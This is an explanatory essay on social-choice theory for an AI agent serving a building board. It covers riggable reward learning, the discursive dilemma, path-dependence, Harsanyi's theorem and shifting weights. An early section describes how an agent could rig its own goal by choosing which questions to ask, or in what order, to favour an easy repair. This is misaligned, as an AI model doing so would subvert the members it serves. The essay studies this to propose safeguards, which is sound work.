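The agent can also stop asking questions early without harm if the committee has already adopted a voting rule and no further answer could change the winner. *The Art of Calling the Winner by Asking Just Enough Questions* (2026) studies methods of this kind. For the Borda count, it bounds how many more questions a method may need than the fewest that would have determined the winner. This bound grows with the square root of the number of options.

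### Discovering a goal and choosing one

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) examines more generally when an agent can influence the goal it is learning. The paper expresses the goal as a reward function, which gives a number to each possible course of events. In its main example, a child decides whether to become a banker or a doctor by asking one parent. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor is worth 1, because banking rewards are easier to get.

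Suppose first that the parents agree, but the child doesn't know what they agree on. Whichever parent the child asks, the answer reveals a fact the child can't change. Armstrong and colleagues call this learning process uninfluenceable, because the goal depends only on the world, not on what the agent does.

If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", the process is riggable. The child can choose a career by choosing which parent to ask, and so learns nothing from the answer.

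A process can also be influenceable without being riggable. Suppose each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. The chance of "banker" is 50 per cent whichever parent the child asks, so the child can't change the expected result. But when the parents disagree, the career depends on which one the child asks.

Armstrong and colleagues tested these cases with simple learning agents on a small grid, where each step lowered the score by 0.1. When the mother was certain to say "banker", the agent learnt to ask her anyway before collecting its reward, because only her answer could settle its goal. It scored 9.5, although going straight to the money would have scored 9.9. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the agent avoided them. Its goal stayed half banker and half doctor until it asked, and under that mixed goal it could score 4.9 by taking the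 money. Under the doctor goal, which it would have learnt from either parent, it scored minus 0.1 when it could have scored 0.9.

If its instructions let it use its own judgement while the board is undecided, the board's agent could likewise have a reason to leave a question open whenever the answer might commit it to a difficult job. An agent could also act like Curello and Sinander's chair without having any view about lifts. If its training rewards finished repairs, and lifts are the easiest to finish, it has a reason to ask its questions in the order that favours the lift.

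When the board's majorities are transitive, the agent gets the same ranking whatever order it asks its questions in. When they form a cycle, there is no majority ranking to discover. An agent usually doesn't know which case it is in, but it can still rig the result, unlike the child whose parents answer at random. If three members rank three jobs at random, and the agent asks its questions in random order, each job comes first a third of the time. An agent that favours one of the jobs, the lift, can use insertion sort to put it first in every cycle, whichever way round the cycle runs, without changing the result when there is no cycle. The lift then comes first in 20 cases out of 54, or 37 per cent. The gain on any one decision is small, but the agent needs no information about the members to get it and can get it on every decision.

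### Safeguards on the order of questions

The board could fix the order of questions in its by-laws. The agent then can't influence the result through the order, but the person who writes the by-law can, particularly if she already knows what the others want. Alphabetical order is no more neutral, since whoever names the jobs determines their order.

Armstrong and colleagues propose a more flexible version of this, in which the agent's goal is whatever it would have learnt by following some default course of action. For example, people could tell an agent to pursue the goal that somebody would have written in an envelope if they had never switched the agent on. The agent can still put its own message in the envelope, but it learns nothing from doing so about what would otherwise have been there. The board could likewise tell its agent to use the ranking that would have resulted if members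 had voted in the order of the rating form. The agent could then ask its questions in any order, but the order would no longer change the goal. The drawback is that people have to settle a great deal in advance. Armstrong and colleagues expect that any learning process that people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable.

A random order gives each of the board's three reachable rankings an equal chance, so nobody gains from it in expectation. Someone other than the agent has to make the draw, and only once, because the agent could otherwise redraw until the lift came first. Ben might accept a lottery between three jobs that the board can't rank, but a random order hides the lottery from him, because he would be told that a majority had decided.

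Asking the board about every pair requires only one extra question and exposes the cycle, but any ranking the agent then adopts must overrule one of the three votes. Curello and Sinander impose transitivity after each vote because this is the only way to guarantee that the winner of a vote always ranks above the loser. However, their procedure keeps that guarantee by never holding the vote that would break it. It seems better for the board to hold all three votes and openly overrule one, under a rule it adopted before voting.

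The size of the majority required can also matter. Salvador Barberà and Anke Gerber studied voting in stages and found that simple majority isn't necessarily the best threshold for a group worried about agenda manipulation. If the board required unanimity and kept a default ranking wherever its members disagreed, the order of questions couldn't affect how it ranked its three original jobs. But because the members disagree about every pair of those jobs, the default would decide their entire ranking.

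The easiest safeguard is for the agent to report the votes it didn't take. Under the ranking it could write "lift above heating: inferred, not voted on", and Ana or Ben could ask for a vote. With ten jobs, the agent may produce a complete ranking from as few as 9 votes, which leaves 36 inferred pairs, and nobody is likely to read a list that long. The agent can instead check, before it books anything, that its first choice has beaten every other job in an actual vote. A job that passes is a Condorcet winner, so it would have come first whatever the order of the votes. In the board's case, the check takes a single vote between the lift and heating, which the lift loses.

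## Instructions that depend on one another

Committees often vote on separate instructions rather than complete plans. Suppose the board votes on whether the budget has a surplus, what to do with a surplus, and whether the agent should hire a contractor.

| | There is a surplus | If there is a surplus, hire a contractor | Hire a contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
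| Chen | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member's answers are consistent. The second proposition, which I'll call the rule, is false only if there is a surplus and the agent shouldn't hire anyone. Ben believes both, so he rejects the rule. Chen accepts the rule but thinks there is no surplus, and she sees no other reason to hire. But the majority's answers contradict each other. The board has told its agent that there is a surplus, that a surplus means hiring a contractor, and that it shouldn't hire one.

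The philosopher Philip Pettit named this problem the discursive dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces it to a legal example that Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described in 1986. A court must find a defendant liable if and only if he had a contractual duty and broke it. One of the three judges accepts both premises, another accepts only the duty, and the third accepts only the breach. A majority therefore accepts each premise, but only one judge would find him liable.

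Voting on whole sets of answers might give the board a clear winner. Suppose Chen's set is the second choice of both Ana and Ben. It then beats Ana's set because Ben and Chen prefer it, and beats Ben's set because Ana and Chen prefer it. But votes on separate propositions don't show members' second choices. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2004) gives one example of a discursive dilemma without a majority cycle over whole sets, and another of a cycle without a dilemma.

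### List and Pettit's theorem

In 2002, List and Pettit proved that the problem isn't limited to majority voting. Their theorem applies to groups of two or more people who judge two independent propositions and a third that links them by "and", "or" or "if ... then". No rule for combining their judgments can accept every combination of complete and consistent individual judgments, always produce a complete and consistent collective set, and meet two further conditions, anonymity and systematicity. Anonymity requires the rule to give all members equal weight. Systematicity requires the group's verdict on a proposition to depend only on which members accept that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

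The board's votes prove the theorem for three members. Two members accept "there is a surplus", two accept the rule "if there is a surplus, hire a contractor", and two accept "don't hire a contractor". Since the voting method can use only these numbers and must treat all propositions alike, it has to accept all three or reject all three. Accepting them gives the board's contradiction. Rejecting them means that there is no surplus and that the rule is false, but the rule can be false only if there is a surplus. Adding pairs of members who disagree about everything extends the proof to any larger odd number. With an even number, the members can split equally over hiring, so that "hire" and "don't hire" have the same support.

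This theorem resembles Arrow's, but neither follows directly from the other. List and Pettit's anonymity condition is more demanding than nondictatorship, and their systematicity condition is more demanding than independence of irrelevant alternatives, which lets a rule treat different pairs of options differently. But they don't need the Pareto condition, so their impossibility result also covers rules that can override unanimous judgments. Later theorists found a closer connection by treating a ranking as a set of judgments such as "the roof is better than the heating". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more general theorem about judgments, which implies Arrow's theorem when no one's ranking has ties.

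Letting the standard of support vary between propositions doesn't help much here, although it is hard to see why the board should treat a question about its accounts in the same way as an instruction to spend money. If each proposition has its own threshold, only one set of thresholds guarantees consistency: the board accepts that there is a surplus only if every member does, but accepts the rule, or hiring a contractor, if at least one member does. Given its members' votes, the board then concludes that there is no surplus, and the agent hires a contractor although only Ana wants one.

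List and Pettit suggest that both theorems depend on how much information a rule ignores. Suppose Ana and Ben had each accepted the surplus and the rule but refused to hire, and Chen had given the opposite answers. All three members would have contradicted themselves, but the totals would be the same as before. A rule that uses each total separately would produce the same result for that board as for the real one, so it isn't surprising that the result can be inconsistent.

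### When earlier decisions bind later ones

The board can avoid a contradiction by deciding the propositions in a fixed order. If its earlier decisions imply an answer to the next one, the board adopts that answer. Otherwise it follows the majority. Here, the first two votes always determine the third answer.

| Question that comes last | Earlier decisions | Answer they imply | Contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
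| Hire a contractor? | There is a surplus; the rule holds | Hire a contractor | Hired |
| Does the rule hold? | There is a surplus; don't hire | The rule doesn't hold | Not hired |
| Is there a surplus? | The rule holds; don't hire | There is no surplus | Not hired |

The agent therefore hires a contractor only if the board leaves the hiring decision until last. If the board instead leaves the question of whether it has a surplus until last, its official position is that it has none, although Ana and Ben think it does and nobody has checked the accounts.

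In *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions*, List (2004) calls a sequential process path-dependent if its outcome depends on the order in which a group or person considers the propositions. In a working paper with the same title, List (2002) distinguishes a strong form, in which two orders lead to contradictory answers, from a weak form, in which the outcomes merely differ. The strong form arises exactly when the propositions that the group would accept if it considered each separately can't all be true together, as with the board's majority decisions.

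The weak form can arise even when those propositions are consistent, if the group fails to accept something they imply. Suppose a fourth member agrees with Ana. The surplus and the rule now pass by 3 to 1, while the vote on the contractor is tied 2 to 2. If the contractor question comes last, the earlier decisions require the agent to hire a contractor, but if it comes first, the tie leaves it open.

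Earlier decisions can override even a unanimous vote. List adapts an example from Pettit in which a three-member government considers more spending on education, health care and defence. Each member supports two of the increases, and nobody wants higher taxes, but all agree that the three increases together would require them. If the government votes on taxes first, it rejects a rise and must later refuse one of the spending increases. If it votes on taxes last, it has already approved all three increases and must raise taxes even though every member opposes it.

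A person can have the same problem. In another of List's examples, somebody is inclined to believe that young people should be free to plan their own lives, and that this makes national service unjustifiable. He is also inclined to believe that national service reduces crime, and that this makes it justifiable. His conclusion depends on which argument he considers first. Gold and List (2004), in *Framing as Path Dependence*, apply this model to framing effects, in which the way a problem is presented changes somebody's choice. One person can solve the problem by having consistent beliefs and accepting what they imply. A group can't rely on that, because its majority judgments can conflict even if every member's are consistent. List proves that the order can matter under any method that treats members equally and always answers every question.

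Path-dependence gives influence to whoever sets the order, and it can also give members a reason to vote insincerely. Suppose the board considers the surplus first, then the rule, then the contractor. Ben believes there is a surplus, but he can prevent the hiring by voting that there isn't one. The surplus then fails by 2 to 1. The board must now accept the rule, which can be false only if there is a surplus, but the majority still decides on the contractor and votes against hiring. List shows that no member can gain by misreporting if no change of order would alter the result. This assumes that extra support for a proposition never makes the group less likely to accept it, and that members like one result at least as much as another if it is at least as close to their own judgments on every proposition.

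### Premises, conclusions and compromises

The board could decide which of the three propositions matter most and vote only on those. Under the premise-based procedure, it votes only on the surplus and the rule, both of which pass, and the agent infers that it should hire a contractor. This is the sequential procedure with the premises first, so Ben has the same reason to deny that there is a surplus. It also doesn't always settle what to do. If a majority had found no surplus, there might still have been some other reason to hire a contractor.

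Under the conclusion-based procedure, the board votes only on hiring, and the agent hires nobody. Ben and Chen both want this outcome, and neither has to give a false answer to get it. But the board records no view on the surplus or the rule. If a firm later offers to do some other work, the agent won't know whether the board turned down the first contractor because it had no money or because it didn't want to spend it.

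A third approach chooses the consistent set of answers nearest to the members' votes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* notes that such procedures result from applying methods for merging conflicting beliefs to group judgments. The usual measure, Hamming distance, counts the propositions on which two sets of answers differ. The board has four consistent sets to choose from:

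| Set of answers | Distance from Ana | From Ben | From Chen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surplus, rule, hire (Ana's) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Surplus, no rule, don't hire (Ben's) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| No surplus, rule, don't hire (Chen's) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| No surplus, rule, hire | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |

The three members' sets tie, so the board still needs a tie-breaker. Each set overrules one 2-to-1 majority, and the distances provide no basis for choosing which majority to overrule.

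The procedure is more useful when the majorities differ in size. Suppose a board of seven has three members who vote as Ben does, two who vote as Ana does and two who vote as Chen does. The surplus passes by 5 to 2, the rule passes by 4 to 3, and the contractor loses by 5 to 2. Ben's set has a total distance of 8, while Ana's and Chen's have 10 each. The procedure therefore selects Ben's set, which overrules only the narrowest majority, the one for the rule, and the agent doesn't hire.

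This result depends on which questions are on the list, but not on their order. Suppose the list for the original board also includes "pay a contractor", and everybody answers it as they answer "hire a contractor". Ana's set now has a total distance of 6, while Ben's and Chen's have 5 each, so the agent won't hire. Nobody has changed their mind, but whoever drafted the list has in effect counted one question twice.

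The conclusion-based procedure seems the best of these procedures for a single purchase, since the members are affected mainly by what the agent does. The premise-based procedure suits a board that wants its agent to apply the same reasons to later cases, but the members have to accept that those reasons may lead to an action most of them oppose.

### How much majority opinion leaves open

The political scientist William Riker argued that when no option beats all the others, majority rule is "theoretically confused and practically inadequate". In *The Condorcet set*, Nehring, Pivato and Puppe (2011) reply to the charge of theoretical confusion by identifying which results can still count as majority decisions. They call a consistent set of answers Condorcet admissible if no other consistent set agrees with the majority on all the same questions and at least one more. The Condorcet set consists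 of all the admissible sets of answers.

On the board, Ana's, Ben's and Chen's sets are all admissible, because each agrees with the majority on a different pair of questions. The fourth set in the table isn't admissible, because it agrees with the majority only on the rule, while Ana's set agrees on both the rule and the surplus. Majority opinion therefore rules out hiring a contractor without a surplus, but it doesn't settle any one of the three questions.

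Nehring and colleagues prove that the admissible sets are exactly those that the sequential procedure can produce under some order. The size of the Condorcet set therefore measures how much the order can matter. A larger set leaves more to accident if history determines the order, or gives whoever chooses the order more results to choose from. The set has one member if the majority judgments are consistent and at least three if they aren't.

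The uncertainty doesn't always spread to everything the board has decided. A question is open only if it belongs to a minimal contradiction among the majority judgments, meaning a contradictory group of judgments that would become consistent if any one of them were removed. If the board also votes to repaint the hall, and this is unrelated to the surplus or the contractor, that decision stands under every order.

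The board can also reduce the risk by changing how its questions are linked. Majority judgments are guaranteed to be consistent if every link is an implication between two answers. Suppose the by-laws say that the board must hire a contractor if there is a surplus, and nobody disputes this. Everyone who votes that there is a surplus must then also vote to hire, so the majority can't find a surplus and reject hiring. This guarantee doesn't hold if hiring depends on two findings, such as a surplus and an unsafe lift, because the board is then in the same position as the court.

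The pattern of disagreement among members can also make majority judgments consistent. List considers groups whose members can be lined up so that, for every proposition, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. If such a group has an odd number of members, the majority's judgments match the middle member's. Ana, Ben and Chen can't be lined up this way, but a board whose members disagreed only about how readily to spend money might be.

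### Decisions from earlier meetings

An agent that serves the board for years accumulates instructions from many meetings, and a conflict between them can be hard to notice. Any two of the board's three majority decisions are compatible, but all three together are not. An agent that compares a new instruction with each old one separately would miss the conflict, so it has to check all the instructions together.

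List's procedure always gives priority to the older decision. He considers this most plausible when the earlier question is also the more basic one, when the law requires the group to follow precedent, when breaking a commitment would damage the group's credibility, or when reversing a decision would cost too much. He also mentions the opposite policy, priority to the present, under which the group accepts the new decision and revises old ones until all are consistent.

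Suppose the board votes on the surplus in January, the rule in February and the contractor in March. If earlier votes have priority, the agent hires a contractor. If the latest vote has priority, it doesn't, but it then has to drop either the surplus or the rule, and the March vote doesn't show which. The order matters under either policy, because the board's majority loses on the last question if earlier votes have priority and on an earlier question if the latest vote does.

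It seems better to treat each decision according to its kind. A signed contract should normally bind the board, because other people rely on it and cancelling may be expensive. A finding of fact should stand only as long as the evidence supports it. If a surplus found in January is gone by March, correcting the record isn't path-dependence in List's sense, because his model holds everyone's views fixed.

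Standing rules are harder. The board adopts them before it knows everything they will require, so it has a reason to reopen a rule that leads to something a majority rejects. But a rule that protects the reserve, for example, is useful only if the board can't drop it whenever it wants to spend more. The members could avoid this argument by deciding, when they adopt a rule, how large a majority is needed to set it aside.

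An agent that acts quickly can also make an old decision harder to reverse. By the end of February, the board's decisions on the surplus and the rule already imply that the agent should hire a contractor. If it signs a contract immediately and the members vote against hiring in March, the cost of cancelling becomes a reason to let the earlier decisions stand. So before an agent commits money based on an instruction it has only inferred, it should usually let the board vote on that instruction, unless waiting would do more harm than a mistake.

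If that vote produces a contradiction, the agent can ask the board which decision to withdraw, but each member would choose a different one. Ana would withdraw the decision on the contractor, Ben the rule, and Chen the decision that there is a surplus. The agent should therefore check the accounts before asking. If they show a surplus, Chen's acceptance of the rule commits her to hiring, which gives her and Ana a majority. If they show no surplus, the rule no longer gives Ana a reason to hire. Unless she has another reason, all three then agree that the agent shouldn't hire.

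## Weighted sums of members' utilities, and weights that change

The votes on the contractor counted every yes and no equally, so the totals would have been the same if Ana had badly wanted the contractor and Ben and Chen had been only slightly against. An agent that knows how strongly each member feels can add up those strengths. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that a group must do this in some form if it wants to choose consistently among risky options and respect its members' unanimous wishes.

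### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi assumed that each member chooses among risky options by expected utility, that the group's own preferences have the same form, and that everybody agrees on the probabilities. He also assumed that the group follows its members when they are unanimous, whether they all prefer one option or are all indifferent. It follows that the group's utility for any option x is a weighted sum of the members' utilities,

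U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x),

with the same weights for every option.

Choosing by expected utility requires more than a consistent ranking. Someone who prefers the roof to the lift must also prefer a 50 per cent chance of the roof to a 50 per cent chance of the lift, if the other 50 per cent leads to the same outcome in both cases. The proof relies heavily on this requirement, which I'll call the mixing condition.

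Suppose each member has the same expected utility under both of two plans. All the members are then indifferent between the plans, so the group is too. The group's utility for a plan therefore depends only on the members' expected utilities. If the agent tosses a fair coin to choose between two plans, each member's expected utility is the average of her expected utilities for the two plans, and the group's is the average of its own. With other odds, the averages are weighted by those odds. A function that preserves averages in this way must be a weighted sum of its inputs, plus perhaps a constant that doesn't affect any choice. Unanimity also ensures that the weights can be chosen so that none is negative.

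The board's ratings illustrate the middle step. A coin toss between the roof and the lift is worth 6.5 to Ana, 2.5 to Ben and 7.5 to Chen. If they gave the same ratings to a fourth job, mending the front steps, none of them would care whether the agent mended the steps or tossed the coin. The group's utility for the steps must then be halfway between its utilities for the roof and the lift.

With equal weights, the heating scores 18, the lift 17 and the roof 16. Because these totals rank the jobs, the agent can consider the firms' offers in any order and still end up with the heating. This choice overrules one majority, since Ana and Chen both prefer the roof to the heating. Choosing the roof instead would give Ana 4 more points and Chen 3 more, but Ben would lose 9.

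### What the weights mean

The theorem shows that some weights exist, but not what they are. It also applies to only one set of members' preferences at a time, so it allows the weights to differ for another board, or for the same board after a member changes her mind.

A fairly small change in the weights can change which job the agent chooses for the board. The agent repairs the roof only if Ana's points count for more than 1.5 times as much as the others', but it repairs the lift as soon as Chen's count for more than 1.125 times as much. To defend choosing the heating, the board therefore has to justify the weight it gives Chen's points to within about 12 per cent.

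Chen would make the same choices if she doubled all her ratings, so her choices can't show which scale to use. "Equal weights" therefore has no meaning until the board chooses a scale for comparing its members' points.

A common suggestion is to rescale each member's ratings so that her worst job scores 0 and her best scores 1. This makes the ranking of two options depend on a third, as Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Welfarist Control Design*, a guide for engineers whose systems share out resources such as electricity. Suppose a firm offers the board a new front door, which Ana and Chen rate 5 and Ben rates 0.

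| | Roof | Heating | Lift | Door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stretched scores without the door | 1.38 | 1.43 | 1.33 | – |
| Stretched scores with the door | 1.48 | 1.43 | 1.40 | 0.66 |

The door comes last, but adding it puts the roof ahead of the heating. Ben now has an option he likes less than the roof, so the gap between his roof and heating scores shrinks. Anyone who wanted the roof repaired could get it by proposing an option that Ben hates. If the board wants a common scale, it should fix the end points before it knows the options. For example, it could set "no repair this year" at 0 for everybody, although it would still have to choose a second point.

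Harsanyi argued for equal weights on the grounds that an impartial person should judge each option as if she had an equal chance of being any member of the group. Such a person would expect a utility of 6 from the heating, about 5.7 from the lift and about 5.3 from the roof. But she can work out these averages only if she already has a common scale for comparing how well off Ana would be with a leaking roof and how well off Ben would be in a cold flat, and impartiality doesn't provide one.

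Some comparisons between people are fairly easy. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* compares a person who finds a mask inconvenient with another who would fall severely ill without one. The illness clearly matters more, though utility theory alone can't show it. Amartya Sen suggested that rough comparisons like this can be enough, because an option may win under every set of weights that people find reasonable. If the board agrees only that nobody's points are worth over 10 per cent more than anybody else's, the heating still wins under any weights within that limit.

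### Objections to adding utilities

Harsanyi took his theorem to support utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise total well-being. Sen also argued that the theorem doesn't prove this, because its utilities only summarise choices under risk. John Weymark later developed the objection. If members are cautious about their own well-being, their utilities rise more slowly than their well-being does.

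Suppose each rating is the square root of the benefit that the member would get. The total benefit is then 140 for the heating, 126 for the roof and 125 for the lift. The lift ranks above the roof on summed ratings even though it gives less total benefit. The members and the group meet all of Harsanyi's premises, yet the group isn't maximising total well-being.

Harsanyi's answer was that the risks people will take for something are good evidence of how much it matters to them. This seems right for comparing one person's own options, but someone who refuses a gamble may simply dislike gambling. A more modest answer is enough for the board. It needs a goal that its agent can follow when a repair might fail, and Harsanyi's formula provides one even if the numbers don't measure well-being. But the objection does rule out the easiest defence of equal weights, which is that every unit of well-being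 counts the same.

Peter Diamond objected to applying the mixing condition to groups. Suppose the agent has one spare heater, and Ana and Ben need it equally. If the group is indifferent between giving it to Ana and giving it to Ben, the mixing condition requires it to be indifferent between either of these and tossing a coin to decide. Diamond thought a group could reasonably prefer the toss, because it gives both of them a chance. He accepted the condition for individuals, because a person choosing only for themselves can't treat anyone else unfairly.

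Defenders of the theorem can reply that a toss is valuable only for what it achieves, such as protecting the agent from a charge of favouritism. The philosopher John Broome instead treated unfairness as part of the outcome. Losing the heater in a fair toss is then better for Ben than seeing the agent hand it to Ana, so the formula can give the toss the higher total. I think this is the better reply. But if members also care how the agent reached a result, their ratings may depend on the steps it took, and the sum no longer guarantees that the order of those steps is irrelevant.

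### Helping whoever is worst off

The philosopher John Rawls started from a similar idea of impartial choice but gave priority to the people who are worst off. For the board, this means choosing the job whose lowest rating is highest. The lowest ratings are Ben's 1 for the roof, Chen's 2 for the heating and Ana's 3 for the lift, so the agent repairs the lift. Like the sum, this rule scores each job separately, so the order of the offers doesn't matter.

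Hall and colleagues explain that the sum requires comparing members' gains and losses, while the lowest-rating rule requires comparing their levels of utility. If Chen adds 3 points to all her ratings, every job's total rises by 3 and the sum still selects the heating. But her 2 for the heating becomes a 5, and the lowest-rating rule switches from the lift to the heating. To use that rule, the board needs to know who would be worst off, but not how much more Ben loses than Ana gains.

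Sen showed that if neither gains nor levels of utility can be compared between people, Arrow's conditions still lead to a dictatorship, even when every member supplies a full utility function. One way to avoid this is to measure each member's gain from a job against a fixed benchmark and multiply the gains instead of adding them, as in John Nash's theory of bargaining. Rescaling Chen's ratings then multiplies every job's score by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same.

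| Rule | What must be comparable between members | Result for the board |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of ratings | Gains and losses | Heating 18, lift 17, roof 16 |
| Lowest rating | Levels | Lift 3, heating 2, roof 1 |
| Product of gains over no repair, rated 0 | Nothing, given the benchmark | Heating and lift 120, roof 50 |

A board that trusts comparisons of both gains and levels can also score each option by a weighted average of its mean rating and its lowest rating. The heating wins if the lowest rating has less than a quarter of the weight, and the lift wins if it has more.

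The lowest-rating rule can make an agent's choices inconsistent when there is risk. A coin toss between the roof and the heating has an expected rating of 8 for Ana, 5.5 for Ben and 3.5 for Chen. The lowest of these is higher than the lift's lowest rating of 3, so an agent that follows the rule would choose the toss over the lift. But the lift beats both the roof and the heating when they are certain, so the agent would switch to the lift once it saw the result. To prevent this, it would have to bind itself to the result or judge the toss by the lowest rating in each outcome, which would sometimes lead it to reject a gamble that every member wants. An agent that maximizes the sum of the ratings doesn't face this choice, which is an advantage if it deals with risk every day. Rawls's rule seems better suited to limiting how badly a member can fare than to choosing every repair.

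### When members expect different things

Harsanyi assumed that everybody agrees on the probabilities. When members disagree, as they do on real committees, fixed weights can lead to a plan that every member would trade for the same alternative. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) illustrates this with a robot that divides a cake between two owners, Alice and Bob. Half the cake is worth 20 to each of them, and the whole cake is worth 30. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot, Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green, and neither cares about the colour.

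If the robot cuts the cake in half, Alice and Bob each get a utility of 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each of them expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. They both prefer this plan, but a robot that looks at the cake and then maximises a fixed weighted sum can't carry it out. With equal weights it cuts the cake in half, because two halves give a total utility of 40 and a whole cake gives 30. If either person has more than two-thirds of the weight, that person gets the whole cake whatever its colour.

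Critch shows that the robot must instead judge an action's value to each owner by that owner's own beliefs, and multiply each owner's weight by the probability she gave to what the robot has observed. *Servant of Many Masters*, which Critch wrote with Stuart Russell, presents the same theorem as a generalisation of Harsanyi's. If the owners share their beliefs, they give every observation the same probability, so their weights stay in the same proportion and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's sum with fixed weights.

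Suppose Chen leaves this year's repair to Ana and Ben, who start with equal weights. Ana puts the chance of snow before December at 0.9, and Ben puts it at 0.3. Snow doesn't affect how they rate the jobs. If it snows, Ana's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Ben's becomes 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. Dividing both by their total gives 0.75 and 0.25. The roof now scores 7.75 and the heating 7, so the agent repairs the roof. Without snow, Ana's weight falls to 0.125, Ben's rises to 0.875, and the agent repairs the heating.

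The weights are multiplied by the members' probabilities because the members compare plans before they know whether it will snow. Since the agent could choose between plans at random, the combinations of expected utilities it can offer form a convex region. Any plan that nobody can improve on for themselves without somebody else losing therefore maximises some weighted sum of the members' expected utilities. Ana's expected utility is 0.9 times her utility if it snows plus 0.1 times her utility if it doesn't. For Ben, the corresponding numbers are 0.3 and 0.7. The agent can choose its action in the snow separately from its action in dry weather, so it chooses the first using only the terms that involve snow, where Ana's utility has the weight 0.5 × 0.9 and Ben's has 0.5 × 0.3.

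The arithmetic is the same as in Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability in light of evidence. A forecaster who was right about the weather would normally earn more trust on the weather, but here Ana also gets more say over which job the agent does. Critch describes this as settling a bet. Ana and Ben have in effect staked their influence on whether it snows, and each expects to win because their own forecast gives them an expected weight of about 69 per cent.

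Ben may still have good reason not to sign. Under fixed equal weights the agent would repair the heating in any weather, an outcome he rates 10. With the shifting weights his expected utility is only 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 10 = 7.3. He could ask for a larger starting weight, and if it were above four-sevenths he would get the heating even if it snowed. The theorem doesn't cover this negotiation. As Critch points out, a policy that ignores one party completely also meets the condition that nobody can gain without somebody else losing, and a usable agreement has to give each party at least what it could get without one.

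### The order of events, and whether the deal lasts

When weights change with events, the final weights depend on which events the agent observed but not on their order, because each event multiplies the weights and multiplication gives the same answer in any order. Suppose Ana gave a boiler breakdown a probability of 0.2 and Ben gave it 0.6, and both considered it independent of the snow. Snow multiplies Ana's weight by three relative to Ben's, and the breakdown divides it by three. Once both events have happened, Ana and Ben are back to equal weights, whichever event came first.

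The order can matter in itself if a member's forecast was about the order. For example, if Ben expected the boiler to fail only after a cold spell, the order is evidence like any other.

The order of the two events can also matter if the agent has to act between them. If the snow comes first, Ana has three-quarters of the weight when the agent books a firm, and it chooses the roof. If the breakdown comes first, Ben has three-quarters, and it chooses the heating. Nobody on the board controls the weather, so no one gains an agenda setter's power this way. But an agent that can decide whether to check the forecast or the boiler log before it books has some of that power, so the board should treat that choice as part of the plan it approves.

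After the snow, Ben may want to go back on the deal. *Servant of Many Masters* says that such contracts could make negotiations more successful if the parties remain willing to uphold them once the implicit bets have been settled. That condition is demanding. Ben would have kept his winnings if the weather had stayed dry, which is a good reason to hold him to the deal, but he may not have understood that he could lose the heating because of his view about snow. The losses also accumulate. If ten independent events happen, and Ana gave each a probability of 0.9 while Ben gave each 0.3, her weight grows to 59,049 times his, and the agent would almost never do anything for Ben even though he is still on the board.

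A deeper objection is that Ana and Ben both like the bet only because they disagree about the snow, and they can't both be right. Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler therefore proposed requiring a group to follow its members' unanimous preferences only where they agree on the relevant probabilities. The group then doesn't have to take a bet that its members all like only because their beliefs differ. Under their conditions, the group uses an average of the members' beliefs and a weighted sum of their utilities, with fixed weights, so no one's weight collapses.

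Both theorems on shifting weights also assume that the members know each other's beliefs and still don't wish to change their own. On a real board, Ana might have read a forecast that Ben hasn't seen. It would be better for her to show it to him than for the agent to reduce his weight because he hadn't seen it, though Critch notes that she might want more weight in exchange for sharing it. For a small board, it seems best to pool information first, keep the weights fixed, and let members who still want to bet do so with their own money.

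### Different attitudes to waiting

Even members who agree about every fact may differ in how much they value the future. Economists usually describe this with a discount factor. If Ana's yearly factor is 0.9 and Ben's is 0.5, a benefit of 10 next year is worth 9 to Ana now and 5 to Ben.

Suppose a firm offers Ana and Ben a repair worth 10 to each of them now, or a better one worth 13 to each if they wait a year. Ana would always wait, because 13 × 0.9 is 11.7, which is more than 10, while Ben never would, because 13 × 0.5 is only 6.5. With equal weights, the group compares the totals, and its choice depends on how far away the offer is.

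| When the first repair is available | Value today of the 10 | Value today of the 13, one year later | Group's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 20.0 | 18.2 | Take the 10 |
| In year one | 14.0 | 13.8 | Take the 10 |
| In year two | 10.6 | 11.1 | Wait |
| In year five | 6.2 | 7.1 | Wait |

The board plans today to wait in year five. When year five arrives, the choice is the same as today's choice in the first row, so an agent that recalculates with equal weights takes the 10, even though neither member has changed their mind. Ben discounts distant benefits so steeply that he barely affects today's plan for year five, but he regains his full influence when that year comes. An agent that had already paid a deposit on the better repair would lose the deposit.

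Jackson and Yariv (2011) prove in *Collective Dynamic Choice* that if members who share a stream of benefits have different discount factors, any weighted sum that counts at least two such members is biased towards the present, even though each member is consistent. They also prove that any other way of combining the members' utilities is inconsistent if it respects unanimity and doesn't simply follow one member. If a population's discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the sum discounts the future hyperbolically, a pattern that psychologists use to describe impulsive individuals.

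They then asked people in a laboratory to choose payments for others who had different discount factors. Three-quarters of these planners were biased towards the present, and fewer than 2 per cent were consistent. About a third acted as if they were maximising the total, and the rest also gave some weight to equality.

Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, reply that the result depends on a hidden assumption that the group must judge the future in the same way whatever the date. Without that assumption, a group can keep to its plans, provided it multiplies each member's weight every year by that member's discount factor. They add that the laboratory choices were all made once, at the start. To find out whether a planner is inconsistent, one would have to ask again later.

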